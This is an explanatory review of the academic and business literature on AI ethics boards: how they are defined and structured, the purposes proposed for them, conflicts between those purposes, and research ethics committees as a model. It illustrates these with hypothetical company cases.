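# Academic literature on the purpose of AI ethics boards and their practical challenges

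## What is an AI ethics board, and who has written about it?

An AI ethics board is a group meant to promote ethical conduct in an organisation that develops or uses artificial intelligence. The names and duties of these boards vary. Microsoft called its board the AETHER Committee (for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), Google DeepMind set up a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board until most of its members resigned in 2022. AETHER advised Microsoft's leadership, while Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Most of the scholarship on such boards dates from 2019 or later. In 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and closed it a week later.

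### Where a board sits in a company

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it day to day with other senior executives. The directors set strategic priorities, oversee the company's risks and can replace the chief executive. The law requires them to act in the company's best interest, which is called a fiduciary duty. They do much of their detailed work in small committees, such as an audit or risk committee. But many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors therefore need an independent ally inside the company, and that an ethics board could be one.

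An ethics board has only the powers that the company grants it. Statistics can mislead because ethics boards and boards of directors are both called "boards". TechTarget, a trade publication, reports an Ernst & Young analysis which found that the number of large American companies in the S&P 500 with a designated committee for AI oversight more than tripled in 2025. TechTarget interprets this as growing attention at board level, so the count probably covers committees of directors, and it doesn't show how many companies have an ethics board.

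An ethics board can report to a company's directors or to its executives. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) mentions boards that advise companies' executive committees. Other boards work at a lower level and get involved when a product team wants to release something. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this kind of committee an "algorithm review board". They prefer "algorithm" to "AI" because many organisations want a single review procedure for all their models, whether or not those models would be called AI. A board can also be outside the company, as Meta's is.

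### The definition

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". In the revised journal version of their paper, they called this a first approximation and said the literature had never properly defined the term. They also proposed a defining function for ethics boards. On this view, an ethics board advises a company's directors about ethical standards, and about ethical issues that affect the directors' own duties, and keeps watch on how the directors deal with them.

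The broad definition is the more useful of the two. Meta's Oversight Board, the paper's first example, decides about posts and does not exist to advise Meta's directors. Google DeepMind's council recommends whether a project should go ahead. The proposed function seems to describe a useful role an ethics board could play in a company's governance, but it fits rather few of the boards that companies have set up.

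*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an "ethics committee" that develops standard procedures for decisions and approves and monitors individual AI projects. The vocabulary in this literature is unsettled, so a search for any single term will miss much of it. The catalogue, for example, lists the committees at Adobe and Sony under "ethics committee", the ethics boards at IBM and Axon under "leadership commitment", and panels of outside experts under "independent oversight".

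### Internal and external, advisory and binding

The members of an internal board are employees, and the company fully controls the board's structure, activities and membership. It may be a permanent team or a committee whose members have other jobs. Its members can easily get information because they know whom to ask, but senior management can dissolve the board at will.

An external board consists of people from outside the company. Schuett and colleagues reserve the term for a board that is a separate legal entity and has a contract with the company. Looser usage also includes a panel of outsiders that is not a legal entity. Outsiders have less to fear from management, but they depend on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

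Some proposals try to combine the advantages of both. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, count a board as independent if none of its members work for the AI company. They also require members to be close enough to the company to see its documentation, data and code, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. This access makes the board better informed, but non-disclosure agreements limit what members can tell the public, and publicity is one of the few ways an outside board can put pressure on a company.

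A board is advisory if the company may ignore its recommendations, and its decisions are binding if the company has committed in advance to carry them out. The strength of that commitment depends on its form, and two of the main sources apply different tests. Schuett and colleagues ask whether a decision is legally enforceable, and by that test they found only one ethics board with binding powers in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board. Hadley and colleagues asked practitioners how their boards decide. Of the eight review boards in their interviews, three had no decision power, while five approved or rejected tools by a vote, by consensus or through their co-chairs. The findings are compatible because a company can require a committee's approval before any tool goes into use, and staff may follow that rule faithfully even though no court would enforce it and management could change it.

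Schuett and colleagues explain that a company that breaks its contract with an ethics board faces liability for the breach, but the board cannot force it to comply. In the journal version, they added that company law can create a firmer obligation, for instance if the company issues a special class of shares and gives the board the attached rights. A board without legal powers still has informal ones, since its members can publish their objections or resign, and employees who agree with them can threaten to leave.

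Discussions of AI ethics boards often refer to an older institution, the research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB). It reviews research proposals to protect the people who will be studied. Researchers within its remit need its approval to proceed, but it is not normally responsible for protecting everyone a finished product might affect.

### Risk to the company and risk to society

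Schuett and colleagues follow an international safety standard in defining risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity. They are concerned with harm to large groups of people, above all threats to life and physical integrity, and they include events that are very unlikely but would be very severe. They look mainly at accidents and deliberate misuse. They are less interested in lawsuits, financial losses and damage to a company's reputation.

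Much of the other writing mixes the two kinds of risk or focuses on risk to the company. Tiell (2019), in *Create an Ethics Committee to Keep Your AI Initiative in Check*, warns that the unintended consequences of AI can pose "existential risks to organizations". In the AI safety literature, the term usually refers to risks to humanity. Hadley and colleagues likewise mention the reputational and financial risk to an organisation that deploys a harmful tool. The two kinds of risk often coincide, since a company that injures its customers will probably lose money or reputation. They diverge when the victims are not customers, or when nobody can trace the injury to the product.

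### An example

Suppose that a company called Larkfield is about to release a new AI model. Testers have found that the model can guide an unskilled person through an attack on a hospital's computer network. Larkfield's analysts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major attack that would kill about 2,000 people, so the expected toll is two deaths. Its lawyers expect that nobody could prove which model the attackers had used, so they estimate the company's liability at close to nothing. An ethics board would have a strong reason to object to the release if it considered risk to society, but little reason if it considered only risk to Larkfield.

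If the second board is internal and advisory, its members can read the test results, question the engineers and recommend a delay, but the chief executive can still release the model on schedule. If Larkfield's release procedure requires the internal board's approval, the company can't release the model until the board approves it or the executives change the procedure.

An external advisory board might never hear about the test results. If its next meeting is two months away and nobody at Larkfield calls an extra one, the model will be out before the members discuss it. But once they know, they can object in public without risking a job at Larkfield. An external board whose contract requires its consent to a release is in a stronger position, as long as the contract also gives it access to the test results. Larkfield could still release the model without that consent, but it would be in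 breach of contract and might owe damages.

A board that advises the directors cannot stop the release, but it can show them the test results. The directors can then order a delay, and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. This helps only if the directors care about deaths that will cost the company nothing. Larkfield might also have a research ethics committee. If the company had paid volunteers to try out the model, that committee would check whether they had given informed consent, but it would not normally consider the hospitals.

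### The literature

Schuett and colleagues describe AI ethics boards as understudied. They cite ten earlier texts, which they sort by subject.

Three texts concern the purpose of ethics boards. Sara Jordan's is a 2019 conference paper for the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019), a companion report for the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, bases its design for an AI research committee on the American committees that oversee research on human subjects, animals and biological hazards. Tiell's text is a short article on the website of *Harvard Business Review*. Morley and colleagues wrote a full journal article, but it is mainly about how to turn ethical principles into engineering practice, and an independent board is one part of their answer.

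Two texts fall under practical challenges. In *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, a 2020 opinion piece for *MIT Technology Review*, Gupta and Heath argue that the international effort to write ethical guidelines for AI will fail if it ignores cultural and regional differences. The piece applies to company boards only by analogy. *Looking before we leap* (2022), by Petermann and colleagues, is a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

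There are also two case studies. Wong and Floridi wrote a journal article on Meta's Oversight Board, and Newman wrote a 2020 report for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which covers Microsoft's AETHER Committee. Two further texts deal with academic research. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about making ethical reflection a condition of research funding, and Srikumar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about ethics review in AI research.

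The tenth text, a 2019 white paper by Sandler, Basl and Tiell on how to build an ethics committee, came out of a collaboration between Northeastern University and the consulting firm Accenture. Schuett and colleagues consider it the most important for their purposes, though they find it lacks breadth and depth. According to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*, guidance on building such committees was "woefully lacking" at the time.

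Half of the ten texts are magazine pieces or institutional reports. Of the five that appeared in journals or conference proceedings, only Wong and Floridi's is mainly about a company's ethics board. The circle of writers is also small, with Tiell, Floridi and Jordan each writing or co-writing two of the ten. Some of them had a stake in the subject. Tiell worked for Accenture, and his article recommends the Accenture white paper as a manual. Floridi chaired the independent ethics board of Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, and three of his co-authors on *Ethics as a service* were its employees, which they disclose in a footnote. These texts are better evidence of what informed people hoped ethics boards would achieve than of what the boards did achieve, though none of this makes the arguments wrong.

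Jordan (2021), in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, asks where a review board gets its authority when no statute provides for one, a question that design proposals tend not to address. "Soft law" means standards and codes that have influence but are not legally enforceable. This list of literature is not complete.

The most important empirical addition since 2023 is an interview study by Hadley and colleagues. They point out that earlier proposals discussed boards' membership, meetings and scope without observing any board in practice. They interviewed 17 practitioners, eight of whom worked at organisations with a review board. Only one of those eight boards was in the technology sector, so the study is much more informative about hospitals and banks than about companies that build the most capable AI models. In a philosophical article, *How Can We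 Know if You are Serious?* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2025), Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade ask how to tell whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic. They argue that the answer depends on the power the office holds.

There appears to be no systematic review of AI ethics boards. Many reviews cover AI governance in general, but they say little about boards. Lu and colleagues reviewed 205 academic and 69 non-academic items and wrote seven sentences about the ethics committee. *Ethical and Governance Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* reviews governance frameworks, drawing on 22 articles, white papers and policy documents from 2020 to 2025. *Responsible implementation of AI in Government* (Peters, 2026) reviews governance and organisational structures in the public sector. *AI Ethics And Governance In Organization* (2026) is closer to the concerns of the literature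 on boards because it lists the limited authority of ethics professionals as an unsolved problem.

Several studies of individual ethics workers in technology companies address that last problem. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes these workers as a kind of entrepreneur, trying to bring new values into structures they do not control. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports that reactions to their goals were mostly positive, but that they still struggled to get their issues prioritised where power centred on product launches. These findings are about individuals, but an ethics board with no say over launches would presumably face the same difficulty.

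## What are AI ethics boards meant to achieve?

Writers have proposed at least six purposes for AI ethics boards: interpreting a company's ethical principles, reviewing its projects, advising its leaders, bringing in outside views, earning the public's trust, and protecting the company from the consequences of its products. Most proposals combine several of these purposes but few rank them, even though a board that suits one purpose can suit another badly. Accenture's white paper *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler, Basl and Tiell, 2019) treats "Why is the committee being created?" as a foundational question. A committee that advises top management on broad policy needs different members, powers and procedures from one that decides whether a particular product can go ahead.

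The main accounts of what AI ethics boards are for date from 2019 to 2022. In 2019, Accenture knew of no data or AI ethics committee with an established record of success, so it based its reasoning on committees in other fields. Later writers have examined how much power ethics offices hold and how companies should classify risk, but they do not seem to have added a new account of the boards' purpose.

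### Interpreting principles

Many companies have published principles for AI, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Northeastern University's *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) calls this in many ways the easiest step, because a company can do it at low cost and with little commitment. Working out what a principle requires in a particular situation is much harder.

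Accenture gives this work to the ethics committee and divides it into three levels. Foundational values are what the company ultimately wants to protect, core principles are general rules that protect those values, and detailed guidance sets out what staff must do to follow the rules. For example, a financial company that values fairness might adopt the principle that it won't treat applicants differently because of irrelevant features, such as their names or neighbourhoods. To apply this principle, it could promise to tell every applicant which factors decided their application.

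The committee would still have many questions to settle. For example, if the company has promised to explain its decisions, the committee must decide whether a list of factors is enough or the applicant needs a narrative. It must also decide whether applicants can talk to someone if they think the company has made a mistake. Accenture recommends answering such questions by going back to the underlying values. For instance, it sees privacy as resting on more basic values, because control over information about yourself supports your autonomy and protects you from harm and discrimination. A committee should therefore ask whether a use of data threatens people's autonomy or exposes them to harm or discrimination.

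Tiell gives an example in which engineers cannot avoid a value judgement. If a company has mostly hired men, a model trained on the company's past decisions will tend to favour men. Engineers can correct this by rebalancing the historical data or adding synthetic records. Tiell describes the correction as introducing bias to achieve fairness. He uses "bias" for a feature of a statistical model and "fairness" for a judgement against a community's values. Engineers can't determine from the data alone how large the correction should be. Somebody has to decide what fair treatment means for this product, and Tiell wants the company to be able to describe how it decided.

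A board that interprets principles well would give similar answers in similar cases, and staff would learn to predict its answers. Accenture hopes that a committee will build up precedents and preserve what it has learned. It also suggests auditing the committee with test cases, which could reveal inconsistency. But a committee could also be consistently wrong, for example by interpreting "fairness" too narrowly every time.

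Morley and colleagues are wary of leaving the interpretation of ethical principles entirely to either outsiders or staff. If outsiders dictate what every principle means, employees may lose the habit of making ethical judgements. But if employees control the whole process, they can choose whichever definition is most convenient. Morley and colleagues propose a compromise called "ethics as a service", in which an independent board supplies the ethical code and the procedures, and the company's staff apply them to products. The name comes from cloud computing, where a provider can supply a platform on which customers build their own software.

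| Step | Independent board | Company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Develops the code with the people and groups that the company's systems may affect, and reviews it regularly | Work within the code |
| Define the principles for a product | Sets the procedure for defining them | Decide what each principle means for this product |
| Choose tools, such as software that tests for bias | Evaluates the available tools and compiles an approved list | Choose tools from the list and use them |
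| Review the product | Sets the review process, including an analysis of possible future harms | Carry out the reviews |
| Record decisions | Has access to the company's documentation | Publish an account of how they followed the process, who made each decision and why |
| Audit | Regularly audits the conduct of the whole company as well as its products | Give the board the documents, data and code it needs |

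Staff review a product at three stages. During validation, they ask whether they are developing the right system, and during verification, whether they are developing it in the right way. During evaluation, after release, they check whether the system still works as it should.

For Tiell's hiring model, the board's code might include a principle of justice, and the staff might decide that, for this product, justice means that equally qualified men and women get interviews at the same rate. They would pick a bias test from the approved list, run it at each stage and publish their reasoning. The board would later audit whether they had followed the procedure and whether it could justify the result.

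Morley and colleagues want the process to include a way of closing down a system that breaches the principles, but they leave an important gap by not specifying who would give the order. Staff would have to condemn their own work to give it, and a board with that power would no longer be merely advisory, as they describe it. They also acknowledge that audits cost money and that nobody yet knew whether the arrangement would work. Digital Catapult, which employed three of them, was trying out part of it.

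### Reviewing projects

A board that reviews projects assesses the harm each proposal could do. Jordan's 2021 article on soft law describes the general aim as applying ethical principles to a specific research problem to improve a technology's balance of risks and benefits. Jordan's 2019 design for a research review committee is narrower. The committee decides how much risk a project poses to people, animals, the natural world and national security. It does not assess whether the technology is feasible, criticise research methods or settle disputes about the value of AI research as a whole.

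The subtitle of Jordan's 2019 conference paper includes the term "risk metrics", and NIST, the American standards agency, lists the paper as a reference in its guidance on AI risk. The companion report sets out a scheme of this kind, which uses categories rather than a calculated score. Jordan adapted it from the system for reviewing recombinant DNA research. Researchers first fill in a form that describes the system, the people who will interact with it, the expected risks and benefits, its access to computer networks and any potential military use. The committee then assigns the project to one of four risk groups, based on how severe the harm could be, whether people could prevent it and whether they could correct it afterwards.

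Group 1 contains systems that pose no threat to human or animal welfare or to people's ability to make decisions, such as a game that adjusts to a player's performance. Group 2 covers limited interference that could arise if nobody takes precautions in time. Jordan's examples are autocorrect software that makes people worse at writing and diagnostic software that makes doctors worse at diagnosis. Group 3 covers significant interference, such as a machine that forms emotional bonds with people, and developers should produce countermeasures alongside the system. Group 4 covers irreparable harm with no foreseeable countermeasure, such as a superintelligent system that replicates itself beyond human control. A parallel scale for autonomous systems ranges from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoid robots.

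A project's risk group helps determine how much review it gets. Classroom demonstrations on systems without a network connection are exempt. For group 1 research, the team only has to notify the committee. Early tests of group 2 systems that involve no contact with people or animals need the committee's approval. If a pilot study uses human volunteers, the committee that protects research participants must also approve it, and a national committee gives advice. The national committee also reviews the most dangerous projects, including any plan to deploy a system without a reliable way to shut it off.

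This scheme concentrates attention on the projects that need it most, but its categories are loose. Group 3 projects appear at three different levels of review, so the committee also has to consider where the system will run and who will be exposed to it. The definitions include no probabilities or numbers of victims, so two committees could classify the same project differently, although Jordan introduced the groups partly to prevent such disagreements. The examples also focus on the loss of human abilities. Diagnostic software is in group 2 because doctors may come to depend on it, yet many patients would worry more about a missed tumour. The word "welfare" is broad enough to include that harm, but a company would need to state it explicitly.

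*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for advanced AI, which defines tiers by expected harm and specifies in advance what a company will do about a system in each tier. If expected harm is the only measure, a small chance of a disaster could fall into the same tier as a much smaller harm that is certain. Jordan's groups mainly determine who reviews a project and how closely, while these tiers determine which safeguards it needs. The paper is about risk management in general, but a board could use its method to check that the company had put a system in the right tier and had taken the measures it promised.

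Accenture describes a simpler procedure that companies could use for ordinary products. The project team makes its own assessment first. If it expects no significant ethical issues, it applies for an expedited review, in which one or a few committee members confirm that judgement or refer the project to the full committee. Projects that may raise significant issues go straight to the full committee. An advisory committee would produce a profile of the ethical issues, while one with approval power would clear the project, perhaps with conditions, or ask the team to revise and resubmit it.

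A reviewing board succeeds if the company causes less harm than it would have without the board. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the harm that a cancelled product would have caused. The number of rejections is a poor substitute. Few rejections could mean that the board approves everything, or that it is effective, since Accenture expects clear submission guidelines to make teams think harder about their projects before they apply. Accenture therefore suggests that outside experts evaluate the committee's procedures and decisions, or observe its meetings.

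### Advising leaders

In *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) want boards to help chief executives choose between two bad options. They describe a drugstore chain that used AI to predict which neighbourhoods would be profitable. Managers realised that the system would consistently recommend closing stores in areas with large minority and low-income populations. Keeping those stores open would lose money, but closing them would make it harder for disadvantaged people to get medicines. The managers stepped in to avoid that result.

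Candelon and colleagues use this case to show the kind of trade-off a board should evaluate. It is not evidence that a board would help, since in their account the managers noticed the problem themselves. A board could have added useful detail, such as how many people would lose their nearest pharmacy and how much money each store was losing. It might also have asked whether a delivery service would meet the same need at lower cost.

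An advisory board succeeds if leaders understand what they are choosing and make better decisions as a result, even if they do not follow every recommendation. The chief executive of the drugstore chain could reasonably accept the board's estimate of the harm and still close a store that was losing far more than expected. Advice fails if it arrives after the decision, or if leaders ask for it only when they already know what they want to hear. Schuett and colleagues have a similar purpose in mind, but they want ethics boards to advise the directors, who can overrule the chief executive.

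Candelon and colleagues doubt that a purely advisory board will still satisfy stakeholders. They want a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair the board and sign off on every AI project, and they want the board to have a veto. This would connect the board's advice to decisions, but it would also put a member of management in charge of judging management's projects. They also insist that the board must not impede innovation, and suggest, without giving evidence, that a stronger and more credible board is less likely to become a bottleneck. That may be true if clear early advice saves teams from expensive mistakes, but a board that uses its veto will sometimes stop a product the company wanted to sell.

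### Bringing in outside views

Employees may not know how a product will affect people whose lives differ from their own. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards* recommends that companies pay special attention to vulnerable people whom their technology may affect. In Northeastern University's announcement of the Accenture white paper, Basl says an organisation will need members of an affected community, among others.

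The proposals differ in how much influence they give to outsiders. Accenture suggests "citizen participants" who can represent public concerns, and notes that oversight committees in other fields often have at least one member from outside the organisation. Jordan wants at least seven members, including one from the community with no ties to the institution. Jordan also wants a member to speak for AI systems as they become more capable, much as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals. Morley and colleagues go further and want everyone whom a system may affect to take part in developing the code, with real influence over the design.

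One community member on a committee of seven can raise an objection, but the other six can outvote it. A larger board could include more points of view, but BSR warns that it may become unwieldy and suggests keeping the board small and consulting other people as needed. That seems sensible for rare technical questions but is less reassuring for affected groups, since somebody at the company or on the board has to notice that a group might have something to say. Accenture also allows one person to serve as both citizen representative and ethics expert. This saves a seat, but a professional ethicist may know little about living on a low income or being stopped by the police.

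To achieve this, a board would have to find the right people, give them enough information to form an opinion, and let them speak while the company can still change the product. A good sign of success would be a change the company made because an outsider told it something its staff had not known. Counting the outsiders on a board would not show whether this had happened.

### Earning public trust

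Accenture argues that obeying the law is not enough to keep the public's trust, partly because the law lags behind the technology. It expects people to place the most trust in companies that can handle data ethically. An ethics board might help build this trust by making the company's conduct more visible to the public. For example, Jordan wants a public register of AI research projects, modelled on clinical trial registers. Candelon and colleagues want the board to be able to publish its recommendations and declare whether the company followed them.

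Tiell is more concerned with the people affected by an AI system's decisions. He wants them to be able to complain to a responsible engineer, an internal committee or an outside body such as a regulator. He also wants companies to give users more control. He argues that people who see several routes in a mapping app feel more confident in the route they take because they chose it. An ethics board could promote this kind of design, and the complaints it receives could show engineers how a system performs after release.

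Candelon and colleagues cite a Brookings survey in which about 66 per cent of people thought that every company should have an AI review board. The survey does not show that people trust a company more once it has a board, or that such trust would be justified.

Trust is a risky goal for an ethics board because a company can gain it without deserving it. A board with famous members might improve the company's reputation even if managers ignored all its advice, which is one form of ethics washing. A better test would be whether public trust rises and falls with the company's conduct. If the board reports that the company has rejected an important safety recommendation, trust in the company should fall. A board that aims for deserved trust must be willing to reduce trust in the company when necessary, and a company that set up the board to improve its image may not accept this.

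### Protecting the company

The business literature is most explicit about this purpose. Tiell presents an ethics committee as a way for executives to limit "downside risks". He predicts that companies that start early will gain a market advantage, while those that delay may lose ground to competitors that manage digital risks better and lose consumers who want fairness and accountability. Candelon and colleagues want boards to identify risks early and write guidelines that protect companies from them. None of these texts measures the financial benefit, and they come largely from people who advise companies for a living. Tiell had ties to one consulting firm, and Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux all had ties to another, BCG. Such writers have good reason to address executives in terms of business risk, whatever else they hope a board will do.

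A board with this purpose would look for products that could lead to lawsuits, fines, scandals or lost customers. It succeeds if it prevents losses greater than its own cost. A company can estimate this more easily than harm to society, because it already keeps records of legal claims and sales. As a result, if a board has several purposes and managers judge it by the results they can count, its members may gradually give more attention to the company's losses than to anyone else's.

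Accenture accepts that companies will judge their committees differently. Some companies may mainly want to reduce risk and liability, while others may want to promote good outcomes for society, and each will have to develop its own measures. This is realistic, but it means a committee could meet every target its company sets without making the public any safer.

### Conflicts between the purposes

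The need for publicity can conflict with the need for frank advice. Suppose a board member writes to the chief executive that a product will probably injure someone. The warning is useful because it is blunt, but if the company ignores it and the letter becomes public, an injured customer's lawyer can use it against the company. Managers might therefore ask the board to write more vaguely or put less in writing. Accenture notes that openness about the committee's work can build trust, but that members need enough confidentiality to protect them. It suggests, for example, that a single member report the committee's decisions while individual votes and comments remain anonymous.

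Publishing a board's decisions but keeping its discussions private is a reasonable compromise, but it works badly if consulting the board is voluntary, because a product manager who expects a public rejection can avoid asking. A board that publishes its decisions therefore needs compulsory review, at least for the products most likely to cause harm, while one that gives confidential advice can rely more on people consulting it voluntarily.

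A board can also find it hard to both help a team and judge its work. Accenture suggests that a committee might work with product teams during development, when ethical concerns can still shape the design. But members who have spent six months improving a product may be reluctant to recommend that the company scrap it. The board proposed by Morley and colleagues would have a similar problem, since it would design the company's ethical process and then audit the results. A company could reduce the problem by having some members advise and others judge, though a small board may not have enough people.

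Commercial secrecy makes it harder to bring in outside views. A community representative who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot ask other members what they think of an unreleased product, and so may have to guess.

Companies and the public can also have conflicting interests over regulation. Accenture tells companies that a capacity for data ethics can help them shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". If a board convinces lawmakers that a new law is unnecessary, the company avoids the cost of complying with it. The public benefits only if the board protects people at least as well as the law would have. Morley and colleagues are suspicious of this motive and suggest that some influential companies have used talk of ethics to delay legislation.

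### A face recognition product

Suppose a company called Tallis has developed face recognition software for street cameras, which compares passers-by with the police's wanted list. A city wants to buy it, and Tallis expects the cameras to scan 100,000 faces a day. About 80,000 of these will be from the city's ethnic majority, and the software wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 of them. The other 20,000 will be from a minority, for whom the error rate is 1 in 4,000. The police will receive about four false alerts a day for the majority and five for the minority, or nearly 3,300 a year. The software should also find one wanted person a day.

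Accenture would probably want a committee to see this product, since it names face recognition as an area sensitive enough to justify at least a preliminary review of every new project. It also offers five possible standards of judgement:

- whether the project advances the organisation's aims and values enough to justify its risks to the organisation and society
- whether it is likely to break the law or a fundamental commitment
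- whether an impartial citizen would think that the organisation had considered the ethical implications carefully enough
- whether the organisation could get the same benefits in a way that fits its values better, without much extra cost
- whether the project could seriously damage the organisation's reputation.

If the purpose of Tallis's board is to protect the company, it recommends the sale, perhaps after asking the city for a stronger promise to cover legal costs. The sale is legal. The contract makes the police responsible for every stop and requires the city to pay Tallis's legal costs if anyone sues, and the police have agreed not to name their supplier. Tallis expects a profit of $5 million a year, and its lawyers put the expected cost of lawsuits and bad publicity at $400,000.

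Suppose instead that the board's purpose is to prevent harm to the public. With the live cameras, the police would stop about nine innocent people for every wanted person they found, and more than half of those innocent people would come from a fifth of the population. The board asks whether there is a better way to get the benefits. The engineers propose a version the police can use only after a serious crime, with a trained officer checking every match. They estimate that it would produce 20 false alerts a year and still find most of the dangerous suspects. The board rejects the live cameras and approves the limited version. It gives no weight to the city's promise to pay Tallis's legal costs, because that wouldn't help the people the police stop.

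The two verdicts are based on the same facts. Accenture's list cannot settle the disagreement, because it includes both harm to society and damage to the company's reputation, and Accenture lets each organisation choose its own standards. Jordan's design would take at least part of the decision away from the company. The product might not fall into a high-risk group, because officers can check alerts and engineers can adjust the software. But Jordan treats surveillance tools as a special concern even when their first use is domestic policing, and would prefer a national committee to review them.

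A board meant to protect the company can be stricter than one meant to protect the public. Suppose Tallis designs glasses that tell blind people which of their friends are in the room, and the glasses recognise only friends who have agreed to take part. The risk to the public is small and the benefit to users could be large. But a newspaper might call the product "spy glasses", and a scandal could cost Tallis more than it would earn from such a small market. A board concerned with harm to the public would probably approve the glasses, while one that protects the company might tell Tallis to drop them.

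## Can research ethics committees serve as the model?

Research ethics committees can stop a project on ethical grounds before it begins. Few other institutions have that power, which may be why Jordan and others took these committees as a model for AI. But the committees protect research participants, and most of the people an AI product might harm will never take part in a study.

### What the committees review

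A research ethics committee reads a proposal before the research starts. It checks whether participants will give informed consent, how the researchers will protect their privacy, and whether the benefits justify the risks. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Many committees sort proposals first, so that the full committee sees the risky ones and one or two members handle the rest. American rules require at least five members with varied professional backgrounds, including one from outside the institution. Members usually do the work unpaid.

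The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) traces modern research ethics rules to medical scandals. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis, for 40 years. It deceived them about the risks and withheld a cure that became available in the 1940s. A 1974 law required committee approval when the federal health department funded research on people. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Respect for persons includes informed consent, beneficence means getting the most benefit for the least harm, and justice means sharing the risks and benefits fairly. In 1991, a regulation called the Common Rule extended this requirement for committee approval to other federally funded research on people.

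The committees therefore have law and money behind them, and many journals won't publish a study that lacks the approval it needed.

Under the Common Rule, a committee also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", a clause quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Much AI research escapes review because it uses public data or existing datasets. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a study that used face recognition to guess people's sexual orientation, and another on recognising members of China's Uighur minority. Both used images from the internet, so neither counted as research on human subjects, and the committees did not ask how the work might affect those minorities.

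### From medicine to consumer data

The idea that companies should have their own version of research ethics committees predates the literature on AI ethics boards. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, the law professor Calo (2013) pointed out that a company can experiment on thousands of customers, using the same techniques as academics, without anyone's approval, even if it intends to profit at the customers' expense. Calo took two examples from the news: the retailer Target had worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant, and food manufacturers were engineering snacks to produce cravings. A company that combined the two methods could learn when a dieter's willpower was lowest and advertise junk food at that moment.

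Calo proposed that regulators or industry commission a new Belmont Report on consumer research. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering, and give it fixed rules. The committee would quickly approve projects that clearly benefited consumers. It would look more closely at projects such as a study of how many commercials filmgoers will sit through before they demand a refund.

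Calo expected that companies would avoid scandals and know better where they stood with regulators, and that for-profit research on consumers would gain some legitimacy. All three benefit the company, although Calo thought consumers would gain as well. Calo also expected companies to try to game the system, and called the proposal a thought experiment.

In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment that had changed the mix of positive and negative posts in nearly 700,000 people's news feeds to see whether the tone of their own posts would change. The researchers had not asked these users for specific permission. Cornell decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* includes Calo's comment that Facebook would have fared better with a review board, because it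 would have had established criteria and a record of why it approved the study. That's probably right, but such a record protects the company more than the users, since a board could have approved the same experiment.

*Evolving the IRB* (2016), by Facebook employees Jackman and Kanerva, described the internal review process the company had adopted. They argued that existing research guidelines did not always fit industry, and that companies should develop practices suited to their own circumstances while respecting law and ethics. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the company said it considered what a study would add to public knowledge and what it might mean for society. The article usefully describes how Facebook meant the process to work, but it is not independent evidence of how well it worked.

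Microsoft had acted earlier. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) described a new ethics framework and submission system at Microsoft Research, adapted to web research. Neither company was legally required to do this.

### How existing committees cope with AI

Petermann and colleagues based *Looking before we leap* on a literature review, workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviews with eight experts. They looked only at Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Most of the literature they found was about universities, and they warn that they could not easily verify what companies told them. Kanerva and Jordan both took part, so the study partly reflects the views of people who had already written on the subject. It is good evidence of the problems insiders recognise, but not of how common those problems are.

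The participants thought that many committees lack the time and expertise to review AI research. For example, a committee may approve a project because the data are anonymous, even though someone could identify the people by combining the data with another dataset. Members also disagree about whether researchers need consent to study social media posts. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends paying members and recruiting them from more disciplines and from the groups that the research affects. It also wants institutions to set up training hubs, where members could look up past decisions and a list of datasets to avoid.

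More fundamentally, the traditional principles assume a researcher who deals directly with a participant. An AI researcher may instead download a public collection of 70,000 photographs of faces without knowing who any of the people are, and so cannot ask them for consent. People who agreed to one use of their data may not know about later uses. Newer principles for AI don't solve this, because most of them concern products rather than research, and they define terms such as fairness in different ways. The study proposes an international effort to write a "Belmont 2.0" for research on AI and data.

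If universities in three countries collaborate on one dataset, three committees may review the project under different laws and reach different conclusions. A 2011 survey of research on American committees found that some approved a project without restrictions while others rejected a similar one. When a company is a partner, the committees may also have to ask who will control the data and the findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants common guidance for such partnerships.

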